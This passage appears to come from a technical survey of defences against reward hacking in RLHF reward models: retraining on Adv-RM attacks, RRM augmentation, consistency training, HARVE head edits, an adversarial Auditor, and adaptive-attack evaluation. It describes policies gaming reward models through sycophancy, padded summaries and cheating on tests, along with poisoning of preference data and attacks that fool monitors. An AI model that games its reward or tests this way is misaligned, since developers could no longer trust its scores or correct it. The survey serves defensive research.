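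Pessimism also doesn't help when the data are plentiful but wrong. If labelers consistently prefer long answers, the preference data cover long answers well, and AdvPO treats the reward model's scores for them as reliable. An attacker can cause the same problem by adding false comparisons to the training set, because each comparison lowers the estimated uncertainty for the responses in it.

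## Can the reward model itself be made harder to fool?

Ensembles and conservative objectives are meant to limit the damage from each reward model's errors, not to correct them. A developer can also try to remove the errors by retraining the reward model on examples of them, editing its weights, or adding a second network that checks its scores. Unlike a KL penalty, these repairs could also help when the reward model filters text from strangers.

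### Retraining on successful attacks

Bukharin and colleagues use the outputs of their Adv-RM attack as training data. They pair each adversarial output with an ordinary response to the same prompt and label the ordinary response as preferred. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and then attack it in the same way.

The ordinary response in each added pair must score above average on the target, so that the new model doesn't learn to prefer poor answers. The attack scores even higher, so the target ranks every added pair wrongly. As long as the new model makes the same error, these pairs change its weights much more than ordinary pairs do.

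Nobody checks the new labels by hand, and the method assumes that each attack is worse than the ordinary response. When people judged Adv-RM's attacks on three large reward models, they confirmed 79% to 100% of them, so at the lower end about a fifth of such labels could be wrong.

The researchers stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. In the synthetic set-up, the highest gold reward a policy reached rose only slightly. A developer who could stop ordinary training at exactly the right moment would therefore gain little from retraining the reward model, but the timing matters much less with the retrained model.

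Accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed. The overall RewardBench score rose slightly, from 83.3 to 84.0, as gains in difficult chat (61.2 to 64.0) and reasoning (89.4 to 90.7) outweighed small losses in ordinary chat (97.2 to 96.1) and safety (85.4 to 85.1).

Two rounds of Adv-RM tripled the compute used for training, from 224 to 672 A100 hours. Ordinary training took 32 hours for the reward model and 192 for the policy, and each round of Adv-RM added 192 hours for the attacking policy and 32 for a new reward model. The total appears to leave out the second reward model that the attack needs.

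Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits to the attacks because they are too similar. For example, if most of the attacks on a model lack punctuation, the model can rank those attacks correctly by learning to penalise missing punctuation. More such pairs teach it nothing about other errors, and may lead it to give low scores to good answers with little punctuation, such as short lists.

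Adv-RM's failure against the retrained model is weak evidence that a different attack would fail. Adv-RM can miss errors that its two reward models share, and it rarely generates text as strange as TOMPA's gibberish. The evaluation could also have missed successful attacks, because DeepSeek-R1 judged whether attacks on the retrained models succeeded, and an attack that fooled both it and the reward model would have counted as a failure.

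### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Data augmentation creates new training examples from existing ones, without an attacker. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) uses it to stop a reward model from relying on features unrelated to the prompt. In the paper's preference data, about 60% of the preferred responses were longer than the rejected ones. A reward model can learn to favor longer responses and ignore the prompt, because both responses in a pair always address it.

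Their method takes each prompt with its two responses and adds the four responses from two other randomly chosen examples. It labels each of the prompt's own responses as better than each of the four borrowed ones, which gives eight new comparisons, and labels every pair of borrowed responses as a tie, which gives six more. A long, well-formatted answer that won its original comparison now also loses to shorter answers on prompts it doesn't address. Before filtering, each preferred response wins five comparisons and loses four, whereas in the original data it had one comparison and won it.

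These new pairs make length less useful as a shortcut but don't rule it out. Liu and colleagues argue that the pairs remove the influence of features like length altogether, but a flexible model could satisfy every label by first checking which answers fit the prompt, and preferring the longer one only when both do.

They started from 700,000 pairs and a model based on Gemma-2-9b-it that reads two responses together and predicts which is better. They ran this model on half of the new examples and kept those where its predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the assigned label, with a tie counting as 0.5. They trained the robust model on the resulting total of 2.4 million examples.

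| RewardBench category | Ordinary model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Chat Hard | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

The robust model also selected better answers. On AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares answers with GPT-4's, the robust model's best-of-64 choices won 62.8% of comparisons after a correction for length, and the ordinary model's won 40.5%. The robust model's choices were also about 40% shorter. Policies trained with DPO on the two models' choices won 52.5% and 33.5%. However, ODIN, an earlier method that only separates length from quality, reached 48.3%, so most of the gain in the DPO policies may come from removing the bias towards length. Without the length correction, the DPO policies' win rates were much closer, at 43.3% and 41.1%.

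To test the effect of a planted flaw, the researchers put the same opening phrase before 10% of the preferred responses in the training data. They then added the phrase to some of a policy's answers at random. Best-of-n picked answers with the phrase less often when it used the robust model. The test is useful because the researchers know exactly what the error is, but the phrase was simple and nobody searched for a better exploit.

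Bukharin and colleagues found *RRM* a strong competitor to Adv-RM, though policy training was less stable with it, and they suggest combining the two. When they tried using responses to other prompts as attacks, none fooled the target reward model on 128 test prompts, while Adv-RM succeeded on all of them. This helps explain why training was less stable with RRM, since the borrowed responses it trains on rarely expose the reward model's worst mistakes.

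The later *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) changes the answers themselves by having a language model write versions that differ in chosen attributes. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes this as strengthening the influence of features that should matter, and *RRM* as weakening the influence of those that shouldn't.

### Consistent scores under rewording

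A reward model should also give similar scores to two versions of an answer that mean the same thing. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested this by applying 28 kinds of change to RewardBench examples. Some put quotation marks around the text, some introduced typos or paraphrases, and others were specific to code, mathematics or safety. The changes should not alter the correct ranking.

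In RewardBench's mathematics questions, every correct answer appears in a box and every wrong one under a heading. When researchers swapped the two formats, one leading reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. Part of its benchmark score evidently came from recognising the format.

To reduce this sensitivity, they paraphrased the training responses and penalized any difference between each response's score and its paraphrase's. The table compares the resulting model with an ordinary reward model.

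| Category | Ordinary, original text | Ordinary, altered text | Consistent, original text | Consistent, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

In every category, the penalty reduced the accuracy lost on altered text, including text altered in ways other than paraphrasing, but it also lowered accuracy on the original text. In safety, the consistent model did worse on both versions, and its accuracy dropped less only because it started lower, just as a model that guessed at random would show no drop.

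The policies still benefited, and when the researchers used both reward models for alignment, outputs obtained with the consistent one won up to 59% of comparisons. But consistency training only links the scores of answers that resemble the training data. It doesn't directly limit the score of a response that repeats the prompt or is gibberish. Wu and colleagues designed their changes by hand, without targeting any particular model, and expect attacks trained on a specific model to cause larger drops.

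### Editing the reward head

Retraining the reward model each time someone finds a new weakness is expensive. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) changes only the reward head, using a few examples of the weakness and a direct calculation.

They first built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs in which one response is correct and the other has a specific flaw. It covers 13 patterns. Eight of them, with 784 pairs, concern law, policy and compliance, and include inventing court cases, omitting parts of a legal test and removing necessary caveats. Two New York attorneys wrote or revised the correct answers, GPT-5-mini introduced the flaws, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The flawed legal answers are on average only 1% longer than the correct ones, so a model can't tell them apart by length. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark.

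Eight open reward models preferred the correct answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs. Some flaws were much harder to detect than others. One 3-billion-parameter model chose the correct answer only 21% of the time when the flawed answer was missing its caveats.

HARVE works on three or four legal patterns that a reward model handles worst. For each pattern, it takes the training pairs where the model prefers the flawed answer, subtracts the correct answer's final vector from the flawed one's, and averages the differences. This gives one direction per pattern, and the space that these directions span is the hacking subspace. If P is the matrix that projects a vector onto that subspace, the new head is

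w_new = w − α · P w

where α sets the strength of the edit. Suppose w is (2, 1), a correct answer has the vector (1, 0) and a flawed one has (0.8, 1). Their scores are 2.0 and 2.6, so the model prefers the flawed answer. The difference between the vectors is (−0.2, 1), and with α at 1 the new head is about (2.12, 0.42). Both answers now score 2.12. With α at 1.25, the head is about (2.14, 0.28), and the correct answer leads by 0.15.

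In general, the edit multiplies the average lead of the flawed answers that defined a direction by 1 − α. When α is 1, the direction has no effect on the head's score, and when α is above 1, the head penalises the direction. Liu and colleagues chose values from 1.10 to 2.50, so all eight edited heads penalise the hacking directions. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model preferred the correct answer, before and after the edit. RM-Bench is a separate test of chat, code, mathematics and safety, and Liu and colleagues used its hard set.

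| Reward model | Targeted patterns | Other patterns | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3, 0.6B | 53.2 → 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 | 56.9 → 62.0 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 59.6 → 59.5 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2, 3B | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 53.0 → 56.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2, 3B | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 69.4 → 70.9 |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 44.4 → 65.1 |
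| FsfairX-LLaMA3, 8B | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 50.5 → 54.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1, 8B | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 54.7 → 61.2 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 62.7 → 63.8 |

The average gain is about 24 points on the targeted patterns and about 5 on RM-Bench, though the paper's introduction gives 21.1 and 2.4. The paper also claims that every model improved on the other patterns, but three of the eight got slightly worse. Some larger losses don't show in the averages. The smallest model's accuracy on code fell from 44% to 37%, and the GRM model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 36% to 29%.

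RM-Bench isn't a fully independent check, because the researchers considered it when they chose α. The gains on targeted patterns may also come partly from how the pairs were made. GPT-5-mini wrote the flawed legal answers in both the training and test sets, so the directions could include traces of its style. The RM-Bench gains suggest that this isn't the whole explanation.

Light fine-tuning on the same examples raised average accuracy on targeted patterns from 62% to about 70%, compared with 86% for HARVE. But that fine-tuning used at most 942 pairs and kept the head frozen, so a more thorough version might do better. The evidence for HARVE is also limited in places, since some directions come from only three pairs.

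The edit leaves the backbone unchanged, so if a bad answer and a good one have the same vector, no new head can separate them. An attacker can also search again using the edited score. Liu and colleagues didn't test such a repeat attack, or whether the edited models produce better policies. *IR³*, which also looks for features behind reward hacking, retrained policies, but on a recovered copy of the reward.

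### Training an auditor against an attacker

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and train a second network, the Auditor, to recognise responses that exploit it. The Auditor reads the reward model's final vector for a response and estimates the probability A that the response is genuinely good. It learns while an attacking policy, the Hacker, tries to deceive it. The Hacker maximises

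R(x, y) + λ · log A − β · KL(Hacker ‖ reference policy)

With λ at 0.5, a response loses 0.05 points if the Auditor assigns it a 90% probability of being genuine, and 1.15 points if the Auditor assigns it 10%. This penalty pushes the Hacker toward responses that score highly and that the Auditor rates as likely to be genuine.

The Auditor's good examples are preferred responses from the original data. Its bad examples come from the Hacker, but some high-scoring Hacker responses are good answers. To exclude those, the researchers compare the direction from the rejected response's vector to the preferred response's with the direction from the rejected response's vector to the Hacker response's. If the directions differ and the Hacker response scores much higher than the preferred one, it is likely an exploit. The Auditor also trains on a store of up to 1,000 older exploits, so that it can still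 detect them when the Hacker's exploits change.

In the second stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward R · A^γ. With γ at 2, a response that scores 4 keeps 3.24 points if A is 0.9 but only 0.16 if A is 0.2. The penalty works only if scores are positive. A suspicious response with a score of −4 and an A of 0.2 would rise to −0.16, so a developer has to set the scale's zero point first.

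The experiments covered sycophancy (abandoning correct answers when a user disagrees), overlong summaries, and cheating on programming tests. The table gives results for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B. The "retrained" row uses a reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs, without an Auditor.

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Summary length, tokens | Cheating on tests | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
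| Before reward training | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Retrained on Hacker outputs | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor did better than retraining the reward model on the same attacks. Beigi and colleagues say this is because the Auditor checks continuously during training, whereas a policy can eventually learn to fool a retrained reward model. But the Auditor is also frozen at that stage, so it can't adapt either. The advantage more likely comes from using a separate network with 25 to 50 million parameters for detection, or from how the reward formula suppresses suspicious responses.

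The Auditor's accuracy is less clear. On high-scoring responses, its two error rates were between 4% and 9%. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the Auditor ranks a genuine response above an exploit 79% to 84% of the time, depending on the problem. With error rates as low as 4% to 9%, it would do so at least 85% of the time, so the figures must come from different test sets.

The Auditor also does worse on exploits unlike those in its training data. When it was trained on sycophancy and tested on overlong answers, or the reverse, it ranked about 76% of pairs correctly. For transfer between either of these and cheating on tests, the figure was 55% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Training took about 72 hours on eight A40 GPUs, and the method requires access to the reward model's internal vectors.

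Beigi and colleagues expect the frozen Auditor to withstand ordinary policy training, because that puts less pressure on it than the Hacker did. Their results support this for the three problems they tested. But they don't report what happens when a new attacker searches for responses that fool both the frozen Auditor and the reward model, as an outsider with access to the combined score would.

### Asking people again

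The older way to correct a reward model is to collect new human judgments on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model on them, and continue training the policy. The new data cover the kinds of response that the policy has started to produce. People can also correct an error that every available reward model shares, as long as they notice it.

The difficulty is finding rare faults. If a fault affects a share q of responses, people need to read about 3/q responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is 300 responses for a fault in 1% of them, and 3,000 for a fault in 0.1%. At an assumed five minutes each, judging 3,000 responses takes 250 hours. The sample would contain only about three examples of the fault, probably too few to change the reward model's behaviour. The policy may also need checking again after every stage of training.

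Combining people with an attacker would make better use of people's time. Bukharin and colleagues trace this idea to a 2016 proposal by Amodei and colleagues to search for responses on which people and the reward model disagree, which they consider expensive and difficult because people would have to take part in the search. Having people check only the finished attacks would take much less time. At the same speed, checking 1,000 pairs would take about 83 hours, and the developer would no longer have to assume that every attack had succeeded.

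Fresh labels don't help with faults that the labelers like, such as flattery.

### What a convincing test needs

Many defences for image classifiers have failed soon after publication. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that tests without such an attack are of very limited use, because existing attacks were tuned to existing defences and may fail against a new one for trivial reasons. For example, a defence can make gradients uninformative without removing any errors.

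Trying to break a defence with adaptive attacks may not be enough to show that it is robust. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose developers had tried to attack them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. For language models, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns hidden instructions in text that a model reads, notes that many academic evaluations still use attacks that take no account of the defence.

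For a reward model, the attacker should optimise the defended system's final score. Against Adv-RM's retrained model, that means trying different second models and starting policies, as well as methods like TOMPA. Against HARVE, it means searching with the edited head, and against the Auditor, it means training a new Hacker on the combined reward. One kind of attack isn't enough, since a search over added tokens failed against a process reward model that ordinary training exploited within 100 steps.

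The results should count a prompt as broken if any of the attacks succeeds on it. Two attacks that each work on half of the prompts could together break anywhere from 50% to 100% of them, but their average success rate would be 50% in either case. The results should also include the number of queries each attack used, because a defence that raises the number needed from 1,000 to a million may be good enough for a service that monitors its customers.

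The test also needs a gold reward that the attacker can't fool. It can use tasks whose answers a program can check, or responses that are bad by construction, such as the empty answers used to test model judges, where every acceptance is an error. For open-ended prompts, people have to check a sample. If they find that none of 300 independent attempts succeeded, the attack's true success rate is probably below about 1%, but other attacks may succeed more often. If they check only 50 attempts and find no successes, the rate could still be 6%.

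Finally, the defended model must still be useful. A reward model that gives every response the same score never ranks a bad response above a good one, so no attack can succeed against it, but it is worthless. A developer should compare accuracy on ordinary pairs before and after the repair, separately for each subject, because *RRM* raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on reasoning. Accuracy alone is a poor predictor of how a policy trained on the reward model will behave, so the developer should also train a policy on the repaired model and have people compare its answers with those of a policy trained on the original.
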